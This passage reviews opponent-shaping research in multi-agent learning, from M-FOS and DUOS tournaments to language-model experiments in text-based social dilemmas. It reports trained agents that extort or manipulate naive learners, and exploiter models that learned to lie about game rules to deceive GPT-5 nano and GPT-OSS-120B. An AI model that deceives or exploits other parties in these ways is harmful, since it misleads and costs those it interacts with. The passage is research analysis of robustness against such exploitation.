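To remove this advantage, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that is given M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, with a policy close to the extortion strategies of Press and Dyson. An extortion strategy set to gain three times as much as its opponent also averages −0.71 against an opponent that always cooperates.

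The result against LOLA depended on how Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy. They used both PPO and a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the best. For each opponent, they reported the better result. In the IPD, only the meta-policy trained with the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA. The PPO version earned −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, which is almost full cooperation. Foerster and colleagues' guess about global search was therefore correct for this game. In matching pennies, both versions beat LOLA, by 0.19 points per round with PPO and 0.10 with the genetic algorithm.

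The original claim about gradient-based rules may still hold, but it no longer supports the idea that LOLA is hard to exploit. The LOLA agent scored about a full point less per round against M-FOS than against another LOLA agent, while M-FOS gained only about a third of a point. However, M-FOS had favourable conditions, since it observed LOLA's exact policy after every update and had trained against LOLA itself.

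The results in Chicken were less one-sided. In Lu and colleagues' version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins 1 point from the other, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. LOLA learned to go straight after a single update, and M-FOS had to give way, with rewards of 0.87 for LOLA and −0.94 for M-FOS. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its starting policy as well, it committed first and scored 0.5, while LOLA scored −1.5. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each because neither gave way, although the same learning rule produces tit-for-tat in the IPD.

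M-FOS agents trained with each other cooperated in the IPD, but only with a schedule that paired them with naive learners at first and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. Meulemans and colleagues later explained a similar route from extortion to cooperation.

SHAPER, from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), extends this approach to longer games in which each decision takes a sequence of actions. *Leading the Pack* (2023) describes the training procedure that SHAPER and M-FOS share. The opponent updates its policy after every game, while the shaper adds each game to its memory and updates its parameters only after the whole series. SHAPER chooses actions based on its memory of its own observations, so it does not need to see the opponent's policy.

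### Best Response Shaping

M-FOS exploits agents that are still learning. *Best Response Shaping* is concerned with an opponent that has all the time it needs to study a finished policy. LOLA and POLA look only a few learning steps ahead, and Aghajohari and colleagues argue that an opponent who optimises for longer may find replies that those agents never prepared for. They therefore train the agent against the end result of the opponent's learning:

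$$\theta_2^*(\theta_1)=\arg\max_{\theta_2}V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2),\qquad\theta_1^{**}=\arg\max_{\theta_1}V^1\left(\theta_1,\theta_2^*(\theta_1)\right).$$

Finding the best reply from scratch after every update to the agent would take too long, so a second network, the "detective", approximates it. The detective takes information about the agent's policy as input and learns to maximize its own reward against many versions of the agent. Because the detective's actions depend on the agent's policy, the agent can be trained by differentiating through them.

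In the Coin Game, the detective gets this information by simulation. For each possible action, it plays out a few steps in which it takes that action and then moves at random, while the agent follows its current policy. The average returns show how the agent would react. If the agent retaliates, taking its coin leads to a lower return. LOQA, which Aghajohari and colleagues describe as strongly inspired by this method, replaces the detective with a softmax model of the opponent.

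Training only against a best responder produces agents that exploit its rationality. In an IPD of six rounds without discounting, these agents learned a "cynical" tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the opponent. Against ordinary tit-for-tat, the best reply is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the last, which leaves the tit-for-tat player with −8 in total. The best reply to the cynical version is the same, so the cynical agent gets 0 instead of −1 in the first round and −7 in total. But two cynical players defect in every round and get −12 each, compared with −6 each for two ordinary tit-for-tat players.

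Aghajohari and colleagues solved this by also training the agent against itself, with a gradient that passes through both players' actions. They prove that in a symmetric game this amounts to maximising the sum of both players' rewards. The agents then learned ordinary tit-for-tat in the IPD. In the Coin Game, they averaged 0.33 points per step with each other, compared with 0.34 for unconditional cooperators and 0.23 for POLA agents. Their cooperation with copies of themselves therefore comes partly from shared rewards, while training against the detective gives other players a reason to cooperate.

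Best Response Shaping agents did better than POLA agents against the tree-search opponent described earlier. That result is stronger evidence than a league score, although the search may have missed a profitable reply. The test also resembled the training that Best Response Shaping agents, but not POLA agents, had received. The method has been shown to work only with two players, and each Coin Game run took 48 hours on one GPU.

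### DUOS: training a learning rule against exploiters

Best Response Shaping produces a policy that is meant to withstand exploitation once it is frozen. Lee and colleagues tried to produce a learning rule that withstands exploitation while the agent is still learning. Their method, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), separates the rule from the policy it trains. In matrix games, one network, the meta-network, reads a summary of each 20-round match and decides how to change the agent's policy for the next. The summary gives, for each possible outcome of the previous round:

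- how often that outcome occurred
- how often the opponent then cooperated
- the agent's own probability of cooperating
- the agent's average reward.

The meta-network also takes the agent's payoff table as input and retains information from earlier matches. For each outcome, it outputs a change in the log-odds of cooperating. After training, it has no access to the opponent's policy, rewards or learning rule.

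Lee and colleagues trained the meta-network to maximise the agent's return over series of 100 matches, each starting from a random policy. They added random noise to its outputs and reinforced the changes that led to higher returns later in the series. If ỹ is the noisy change after match *k*, *G* the weighted return from later policies and *b* the average of *G* in three other series with the same starting policies, the contribution to the gradient is

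$$\hat g_k=(G_k-b_k)\,\nabla_\omega\log\bar\pi_\omega(\tilde y_k\mid\mathcal H_k),$$

where ℋ is the agent's history and π̄ gives the probability of each noisy change. This is REINFORCE with policy updates in place of actions, and it requires no derivative of the opponent's learning.

In the first phase, Lee and colleagues gave 40% of the training weight to self-play, 40% to naive learners and the rest to players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. In self-play, they credited both copies with the average of their rewards, so the training objective directly rewards cooperation between copies, as in *Best Response Shaping*.

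The second phase had six rounds of training against exploiters. In each round, Lee and colleagues froze the rule but let it keep updating its policy, and trained a new exploiter to earn as much as possible over a whole series. The exploiter could see DUOS's current policy before choosing its own. They then resumed training the rule against a mixture of exploiters, copies of itself, naive learners and fixed strategies.

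To measure the effect, they trained fresh exploiters against the rule as it was before and after this second phase. Their measure is how much more the exploiter earns per round than a reference strategy would earn against the same rule. The reference is equilibrium play in matching pennies and tit-for-tat in the IPD:

| Game | Before | After | Change, with 95% interval | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
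| Matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 | −0.232 (−0.292 to −0.171) | 10 of 10 |
| IPD | 0.106 | 0.078 | −0.029 (−0.114 to +0.057) | 3 of 5 |

In matching pennies, the exploiter gains what the agent loses, so exploiter training reduced the agent's loss by about 60%. DUOS also improved against opponents it had not trained with. In this game, it lost narrowly to M-FOS and SHAPER before the second phase and beat both afterwards.

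In the IPD, the interval includes zero, so there is no clear evidence that exploiter training helped. The measure also doesn't include DUOS's losses, which in this game can be larger than the exploiter's gain. An exploiter that trained longer might have gained more in either game.

### The tournament

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in tournaments in five games: the IPD, matching pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Coin Game. In Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely hunt a hare alone. Before admitting other methods, the researchers checked their own versions against the published results:

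- M-FOS passed in the matrix games and did better in the Coin Game than its developers had reported.
- SHAPER fell slightly short in the IPD. Lee and colleagues admitted it with a warning.
- Reciprocator, which gives the agent extra reward tied to its opponent's returns, passed with its developers' code but not with their published formula. Its Coin Game check was inconclusive.
- COALA-PG has no public code. A reconstruction learned to shape naive learners but failed to reproduce training in a mixed group, so it entered only the IPD.
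- Advantage Alignment and LOQA failed in the IPD and did not take part.

All six of Lee and colleagues' runs of Advantage Alignment failed. They found no public code for its IPD experiment, so they rebuilt the method on LOQA's code. They made three runs with LOLA's payoffs and three with every payoff raised by 1.5, because Duque and colleagues had not reported the payoffs they used. LOQA reproduced its published policy in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with the settings in its released code.

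LOLA and POLA took part in the four matrix games, with versions that infer the opponent's policy from its moves. In the IPD, mutual cooperation paid 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The table gives average rewards per round over 50 matches:

| Opponent | DUOS's reward | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
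| Reciprocator | 2.53 | 1.82 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS, history-based version | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| COALA-PG reconstruction | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| POLA | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |

Excluding self-play, DUOS had the highest average, 2.18, although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. LOLA came second with 1.96. Much of DUOS's lead came from exploiting the naive learner. Without that pairing, DUOS averaged 1.93 and LOLA 1.83.

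M-FOS and LOLA earned 1.66 and 1.53 against each other, so neither took much advantage of the other. The M-FOS agents in this tournament had trained only against naive learners, whereas Lu and colleagues had trained theirs against LOLA. A shaper that can exploit one learning rule therefore does not necessarily exploit another, and a tournament of shapers that weren't trained against their specific opponents can understate how much an adversary could exploit a particular rule by training against it.

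Lee and colleagues scaled the scores in each of the five games so that the best method got 1 and the worst 0. Averaged across the games, DUOS scored 0.82, SHAPER 0.71, M-FOS 0.61 and the naive learner 0.39. DUOS came first only in the IPD. In the Coin Game, it came third of five, and its rule had turned into plain REINFORCE with no shaping. The evidence that DUOS can shape opponents therefore comes from matrix games.

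In Chicken, resisting exploitation can conflict with earning a high reward. Lee and colleagues applied the rule trained on the IPD to Chicken without retraining it. It did not give way to M-FOS, and the two mostly crashed, so DUOS earned only 0.11 per round. A rule trained on Chicken itself gave way and earned 0.98, while M-FOS earned nearly 4. A new exploiter earned 0.885 more per round than tit-for-tat did against the rule that gave way, but only 0.020 more against the rule that did not. Giving way is the best reply to an opponent that will not swerve, so an agent that maximises its own return may learn to accept exploitation.

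### How shaping can protect an agent or exploit a learner

How an agent responds to its opponent can give a selfish opponent a reason to cooperate, but it can also make a naive opponent cooperate for very little in return. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a review of risks from interacting AI systems, uses M-FOS's manipulation of a naive learner as a case study.

Being shaped can help or hurt a naive learner. Two naive learners in the IPD get about −2 each. A naive learner paired with LOLA gets about −1.5, so it gains, though less than LOLA does. Against M-FOS it gets −2.14, slightly less than against another naive learner. A better shaper can therefore increase its own reward at the naive learner's expense.

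Advantage Alignment can exploit naive learners too, at least in theory. In the made-up game used earlier to illustrate LOLA, agent 2 does a favour with probability *y*, and agent 1 returns it with probability *x*. A favour costs 1 and is worth 2 to the other agent. With exact advantages and no discounting, agent 1's Advantage Alignment gradient is

$$-y+2\beta\,y(1-y)(2-x).$$

The first term is the cost of returning favours. The second is agent 1's advantage from receiving a favour, (1 − *y*)(2 − *x*), multiplied by the probability *y* of receiving one, the 2 points agent 2 gains when agent 1 returns it, and β. If agent 2 is a naive learner, its gradient is 2*x* − 1. For β above 1/3, both gradients are zero at

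$$x=\tfrac12,\qquad y=1-\frac1{3\beta}.$$

Agent 1 then returns just enough favours to leave agent 2 indifferent. With β = 1, agents that start at *x* = *y* = 0.5 and learn in small steps settle at *y* = 2/3, where agent 1 gets 1 per round and agent 2 gets nothing. A larger β raises agent 1's payoff at the resting point, but agent 2's stays at zero. LOLA led to equal shares in this game when its look-ahead rate was high enough, but Advantage Alignment does not, because its extra term shrinks as agent 2's cooperation becomes predictable.

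In this game only one agent can shape the other. The equal split of gains between two Advantage Alignment agents in the IPD depends on each agent shaping the other.

### Which tests Advantage Alignment has faced

Small-network agents trained with Advantage Alignment have faced only frozen or scripted opponents. Their Coin Game league included M-FOS and POLA agents, but these had finished training and could not adapt to them. The greedy agents in Commons Harvest had not trained against an Advantage Alignment policy either. Duque and colleagues did not train an exploiter against a frozen Advantage Alignment policy, although several of them had already built a tree-search exploiter for the Coin Game in *Best Response Shaping*. Researchers have since trained exploiters against language models that learned with Advantage Alignment.

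Advantage Alignment may do well in the frozen-policy test because it assumes an opponent that has already learned the value of each action, and a trained exploiter is close to that.

A contest between learning rules would be a harder test. Lee and colleagues' tournament could have been such a contest if their reproduction of Advantage Alignment had worked. An adversary might try to manipulate the agent's expectations. In the IPD, the opponent's cooperation is worth 2 points to the agent. If the agent expects cooperation with probability *p*, cooperation raises the agent's advantage in that round by 2(1 − *p*), and defection lowers it by 2*p*. At *p* = 0.1, cooperation adds 1.8 and defection subtracts only 0.2. An opponent that had taught the agent to expect defection would therefore get a large response to each rare act of cooperation and little punishment for defecting. The proofs and the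 published experiments with small networks don't show whether an adversary could profit from this.

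## Experiments with language models

Small networks begin with random behaviour and have to discover cooperation during training. Language models start closer to cooperation, because training on human text and human feedback has given them social habits. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes them as surprisingly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one study it covers, three models cooperated at least as much as a typical human player. In another, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after a single defection by its opponent.

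In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (first released in November 2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues asked whether these habits survive ordinary reinforcement learning. They found that it made the models greedy, and then trained models with Advantage Alignment instead.

### Three games in text

The researchers used three games of ten rounds each. The first is the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). Each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The game probably appeared in the models' training data, so the prompt labels the actions A and B and does not name the game. The game is still easy to recognize, because most texts about it use the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

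Split No-Comm is a text version of the negotiation game in which both agents state their claims at the same time. In every round they divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each agent values each kind of item at 1 or 10 points apiece, and both agents can see all the values. The total value is the same for both, but they always value at least one kind of item differently. If their claims to one kind of item add up to more than ten, they share those items in proportion to the claims.

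Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Two agents divide ten coins, and each receives a different secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Neither can tell from its own hand who has won. The agents take turns sending one message each, and then both state how many coins they claim. After the round, both agents see both hands and both claims, so they can retaliate against lying as well as greed.

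The rules determine how much cooperation and greed are worth. A cooperator claims all of an item that it values more, none of an item that the other values more, and half if the values are equal. A greedy player always claims everything. The table gives the average points per round, assuming that all permitted item values are equally likely and that cooperators report their hands honestly:

| Player and opponent | IPD | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
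|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 3 | 127.5 | 50 |
| Two greedy players | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Greedy player against a cooperator | 5 | 141.7 | 52.5 |
| Cooperator against a greedy player | 0 | 68.3 | 25 |

In Trust-and-Split, only the agent with the losing hand has to choose between cooperation and greed, because the winner claims ten coins even when cooperating. If the loser also claims ten, it gains 5 points and the winner loses 50. As in the original negotiation game, the gain from greed is small compared with the harm to the other agent, so even weak reciprocity can deter it.

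### Ordinary training makes the models greedy

Piche and colleagues call their naive method multi-agent GRPO. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a common method for training language models by reinforcement learning. The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the group's rewards, so GRPO needs no critic. In the multi-agent version, both agents are naive learners, and one model plays both sides with a different prompt for each.

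The experiments used four models from three families: Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. After training, every model's average reward in all three games was at the level of two greedy players playing each other.

In the IPD, every model began above the greedy level and drifted down. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly rose above that level before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved straight to greedy play. The drift away from existing cooperation is therefore clearest in the IPD. The other games mainly show that naive training fails to produce lasting cooperation.

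Greedy agents in Trust-and-Split kept reporting their hands honestly, then claimed all ten coins. When both players always claim ten, lying gains nothing because the messages no longer affect either player's payoff.

The reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to cause the greed. When the researchers trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards in Trust-and-Split, the agents cooperated fully with each other, but greedy agents exploited them. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning changes social behaviour in ways that depend on the reward. Its agents played games such as Avalon and became good at inferring hidden roles from discussion.

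### Adapting Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues rule out LOLA for language models because its computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters. They train only LoRA adapters, small matrices whose product the model adds to its fixed weights. An adapter has about 0.1% as many parameters as the model, or seven million for a model with seven billion. Even at that size, the matrix of mixed derivatives for two adapters would have 49 trillion entries.

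LOLA never has to construct this matrix, so quadratic scaling is not the whole explanation. Noise is at least as serious an obstacle. Foerster and colleagues used 4,000 episodes per update even for small networks, whereas these experiments use 64 or 128 games.

Advantage Alignment avoids second derivatives, but it needs estimates of both agents' advantages, and the critics that would normally provide them often work badly when training language models. Standard GRPO avoids a critic by sampling several continuations from the same starting point. In a game of many rounds, it would need several continuations from every position reached, so the number of games would grow exponentially with the number of rounds. With two continuations per round, ten rounds would require 1,024 games.

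The researchers instead play *K* games that share a random seed, so that the item values or hands are the same in each. For every round *t*, they compare an agent's return in one game with its average return in the others:

$$A^{j,(k)}_t=G^{j,(k)}_t-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\ne k}G^{j,(m)}_t.$$

Here *G* is the discounted sum of agent *j*'s rewards from round *t* to the end of game *k*. Luck with the hands affects all *K* games equally, so it cancels out.

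Suppose *K* is 4 and two rounds of the IPD remain. In three of the games both agents cooperate until the end, and in the fourth both defect. Without discounting, agent 1's returns are 6, 6, 6 and 2. Its advantage is 2 − 6 = −4 in the fourth game and 6 − 14/3, or about +1.33, in each of the others.

A perfect critic that saw each game's history would give an advantage of zero in all four games if the agents were behaving as expected. The group baseline gives nonzero advantages because games that share a seed can still have different histories. In the ordinary policy gradient, this difference averages out because it does not depend on the agent's current action. But it remains in the sum of past advantages that Advantage Alignment uses to weight the opponent's advantage. In the fourth game, that sum becomes more negative with every defection, even if agent 1 expects the defections. The group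 baseline can therefore preserve an incentive to retaliate that an accurate critic would remove, as long as other games in the group go better.

A second, less welcome effect is that the "past" advantages depend partly on what agent 1 does now, because the return from an earlier round includes all later rewards. This introduces a covariance that the derivation does not contain, as does the original method's use of a single episode for both factors. Both effects follow from the formula rather than from an experiment that isolates them.

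Like Duque and colleagues, the researchers keep a buffer of earlier versions of the agent as training opponents. The opponent is one of these versions in half of the games and the current agent in the other half. Each stored version is only an adapter, so it takes little memory. The buffer made no noticeable difference to naive training, so the naive agents in the main comparison trained without it.

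The weight β of the Advantage Alignment term was 0.5 in the IPD, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greedy behavior. Agents behaved like naive learners when the weight was too small, and when it was too large they could increase the Advantage Alignment term by making their own advantages negative, since the product of two negative advantages is positive.

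These weights are not comparable between games because the researchers divide all rewards by 5 in the IPD and by 100 in the other games. The ordinary term contains one advantage and the extra term contains two, so dividing the rewards by *c* divides the extra term's relative weight by *c*. For the original rewards, the three equivalent weights are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.02. Anyone who applies the method to a game with a different reward scale has to set β again.

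As with small networks, only training requires both agents' rewards, which here depend on both secret hands. Once trained, an agent sees only the prompt, the messages and the results of earlier rounds.

### Cooperation without giving in

Piche and colleagues trained Advantage Alignment agents with eight random seeds in each game. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the agents cooperated with each other and with an unconditional cooperator. Against a player that always defects, they lost the first round by cooperating and then defected. Tit-for-tat averages 0.9 points per round against this opponent over ten rounds, compared with 1 for permanent defection. In a sample game, an agent defected once after its opponent had defected and resumed cooperating when the opponent did.

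In Split No-Comm, the agents achieved about 86% of what the researchers call full cooperation efficiency. If this means 86% of the payoff from full cooperation, the agents obtained about 60% of the possible gain from cooperating, since two greedy players already get 65% of that payoff.

The agents' scores fell only slightly against a greedy player. As in the original negotiation game, this is weak evidence that they resist exploitation, since even an agent that always cooperates in Trust-and-Split scores only 2.5 points less against a greedy player than it would by being greedy too. The agents' behaviour in Trust-and-Split is better evidence, because they almost always became greedy when paired with greedy agents, which reduces the opponent's payoff from 52.5 to 27.5.

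The first version of the paper compared the strategy in Split No-Comm to Grim, which never forgives a defection. The latest version includes a sample game in which an agent retaliates for two rounds and later cooperates again. This game shows that the agent can forgive, but not how often it does.

In Trust-and-Split, successful agents learned to claim close to ten coins with a winning hand and close to none with a losing one. They also handled different descriptions of the hands, although the researchers checked this only through informal interaction with the agents. In one game, an agent with a losing hand claimed all ten coins because its opponent had done the same in the previous round. The opponent then claimed nothing, and the agent did the same in return.

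Training did not always succeed. In Trust-and-Split, agents learned to cooperate in six of the eight runs and to act greedily in the other two. In Split No-Comm, two runs also stayed at the greedy level and a third fell slightly below the maximum. One run in the IPD was unstable.

The researchers attribute the poor runs to a mismatch between two programs, one that generates the text and one that calculates the updates. Over time, the two assigned different probabilities to the same words. This led to poor updates, and the models' language drifted until they often failed to follow the required format. Better software might prevent some of these failures, but with the current method, a developer would have to test each trained agent before relying on it.

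To help identify what produced the cooperation, the researchers ran an ablation that kept the buffer of earlier agents but set β to zero, which turns the method back into multi-agent GRPO. Agents did not learn to cooperate in any of the three runs. Varied opponents were therefore not enough in this set-up, although Weis and colleagues had obtained cooperation without a shaping term by adding random fixed players. Past versions of the same agent are probably less varied than those players.

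### Training an exploiter

Piche and colleagues also tested agents against a trained exploiter, which had not been done for small networks. They used Trust-and-Split and trained the exploiter with multi-agent GRPO.

For comparison, they trained exploiters against two OpenAI models that had received no special training for the game. These were GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, which they ran at low reasoning effort.

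The exploiters learned to lie about the rules of rock-paper-scissors. An exploiter with the losing hand would claim that its hand won and propose a division in its own favour. Both models accepted these false claims, although anyone who knows the game could check them. In a sample game, GPT-OSS-120B worked through the arithmetic in its reasoning but did not consider that its opponent might be lying.

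A successful lie harms the victim far more than it helps the liar. A liar with a losing hand gets ten coins worth 1 point each, while the victim gives up coins that would have been worth 100 points to it in total. If the victim believed every lie, the liar would average 55 points per round and the victim nothing, compared with 50 each if both cooperated.

Exploiters that trained against Advantage Alignment agents ended up cooperating. This makes sense if those agents reciprocated, because a lie could gain at most 10 points, but the liar would lose 25 on average if the other agent played greedily in the next round.

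The comparison with the OpenAI models doesn't show how much of the resistance comes from Advantage Alignment. Those models were playing the game for the first time, whereas the Advantage Alignment agents had trained on it for about 48 hours on one GPU. Any agent with that much practice might have learned which hand wins. A greedy agent trained with GRPO would also be hard to exploit, since it never gives up coins voluntarily. The Advantage Alignment agents differ in that the exploiter earned the most by cooperating with them.

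In the first version of the paper, the researchers used only one run against GPT-5 nano, because of the cost, and six Advantage Alignment agents, which they chose because the agents had learned to cooperate. The latest version has three runs against GPT-OSS-120B and eight against Advantage Alignment agents. Selecting cooperative agents overstates how often an exploiter would learn to cooperate, but it doesn't make the method look harder to exploit than it is, since the excluded agents were greedy.

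An exploiter may need more training time than these runs allowed. Each run against an Advantage Alignment agent took about 12 hours, compared with 56 hours against GPT-OSS-120B. The larger model takes longer to generate text, so we can't infer from these times how many updates each exploiter made. In the run against GPT-5 nano, exploitation began only after about 150 updates, so GPT-5 nano would have looked safe in a shorter run.

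Some kinds of exploitation would also be hard to detect. Even a tit-for-tat player cannot punish a lie in the last of ten rounds. An exploiter that recognised the last round could gain 10 points whenever it had the losing hand, or 5 on average. That would add only 1% to the 500 points it gets by cooperating throughout, and noise in training could easily hide so small a gain. Training can also reinforce only what the exploiter tries, and a more capable exploiter might try persuasive messages that a small model would rarely produce.

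Reciprocity is easier in these games than in many negotiations because the prompts state the rules and the agents can detect any lie from the outcome of each round. Two agents that never learned each other's true values could not tell whether a high claim was honest or greedy. All the tests involve only two agents. The formula extends to larger groups, as in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, but Piche and colleagues leave such games with language models to future work.

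### ShapeLLM: shaping a model that is still learning

In the exploiter test, the Advantage Alignment agent no longer learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, ICLR 2026) instead examines a language model whose opponent influences it during training. The paper's method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models.

SHAPER stores its experience in the memory of a recurrent network. Most language models have no such memory, so before each move ShapeLLM puts a summary into the shaper's prompt, with the last pair of actions and the number of times each outcome has occurred. In the IPD, for example, the summary might list one round of mutual cooperation, two in which only the shaper defected and three of mutual defection.

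The naive learner receives only the rules and the last pair of actions as input. As in SHAPER's training, the learner updates after every game, while the shaper updates only after a series of games, here five games of 20 rounds each. Both use PPO. The shaper has no access to the learner's parameters, rewards or updates, so it can influence the learner only through its moves.

Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about two billion parameters, and chose each move by writing a single token. Segura and colleagues compared pairs of naive learners with pairs consisting of a shaper and a naive learner. The table gives the average points per round after training:

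| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| IPD with a changed reward for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this IPD, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and its opponent gets 0. To reach its score, the shaper must have defected almost all the time while the learner still cooperated. As with M-FOS, no fixed policy could achieve this against an opponent that replied optimally. Such an opponent would limit the shaper to about 3.67.

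The shaper reached this outcome in stages. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The last stage probably worked because the learner had almost stopped trying defection. A policy gradient can reinforce only actions that the agent sometimes takes, so a learner that nearly always cooperates gets little evidence that defection would earn more reward.

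In Chicken, one naive learner ended up swerving and the other going straight, and which one swerved was random. Early in training, the shaper stopped swerving and forced the learner to give way. In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners hunted hares, the safe but less rewarding choice. With a shaper, every pair learned to hunt stags together.

For the experiment in the last row of the table, Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, more than the 4 it would get by defecting against a cooperator. The shaper then taught the learner to cooperate and cooperated in return. They also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' rewards, but this led towards an outcome in which the shaper cooperates and the other agent defects. ShapeLLM therefore produces cooperation when the shaper itself prefers it, but exploits the learner under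 ordinary IPD rewards.

The researchers checked whether the extra information in the prompt could explain ShapeLLM's results. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current game, but no memory of earlier games. This did not change the results in the IPD or matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed player at first seemed to have an advantage, scoring 2.60 against 1.38. But when the researchers changed the tokens for its opponent's actions, which also changed the opponent's initial behaviour, it scored 1.00 and the opponent scored 3.00. ShapeLLM won against the same opponent, so the extra information alone does not explain its success.

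The result in matching pennies calls for more caution, because the shaper's nearly perfect score may come partly from learning faster than its opponent. With the usual settings, pairs of naive learners became predictable in this game, so the researchers cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth of its usual value. The shaper's learning rate was then more than twice the learner's. The test with extra information does not rule out an advantage from faster learning, because both players in it used the lower rate. In the IPD, the shaper's learning rate was only a tenth of the learner's, so this explanation does not apply there.

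ShapeLLM also succeeded in the IPD against learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, but the researchers trained a new shaper for each. They tested shapers against their training partners, so the experiments do not show that a finished shaper could manipulate an unfamiliar learner. The experiments also do not include conversation, larger models or games with more than two actions.

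Neither study tested whether an Advantage Alignment agent can be exploited while it is still learning. Piche and colleagues trained exploiters against Advantage Alignment agents that had stopped learning. Segura and colleagues shaped language models that were still learning, but these were all naive learners. A developer who keeps updating an Advantage Alignment agent on its interactions with others therefore can't rely on either result. Lee and colleagues designed DUOS to make agents resist exploitation while they are learning, but it trains small policies, not language models.

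### Larger and newer models

A much smaller model exploited GPT-OSS-120B, which suggests that stronger models do not necessarily resist manipulation without special training. However, low reasoning effort may have made the deception easier.

*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) gives further reason for doubt. In its experiments, language models played a game between a seeker and a hider against increasingly sophisticated opponents. The most advanced opponent uses a model of how another agent learns. Against it, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version did worse, scoring −13.0 and −16.1. More reasoning effort did not consistently improve performance either. Some of the open models being compared also had different prompts and computing budgets, so those comparisons do not isolate the effect of size.

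Before each move, the researchers had the model estimate its opponent's strategy, predict the opponent's next action and state the best reply. This helped GPT-5.4 when it played the hider, but it hurt Qwen2.5 against a simple opponent that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones.

Training against one opponent also did not guarantee success against another. A model trained against the most advanced scripted opponent scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider when it played GPT-5.4. These results suggest that neither scale nor practice against a single kind of opponent reliably protects a model against a new one. The game is not a social dilemma, so it does not test cooperation.
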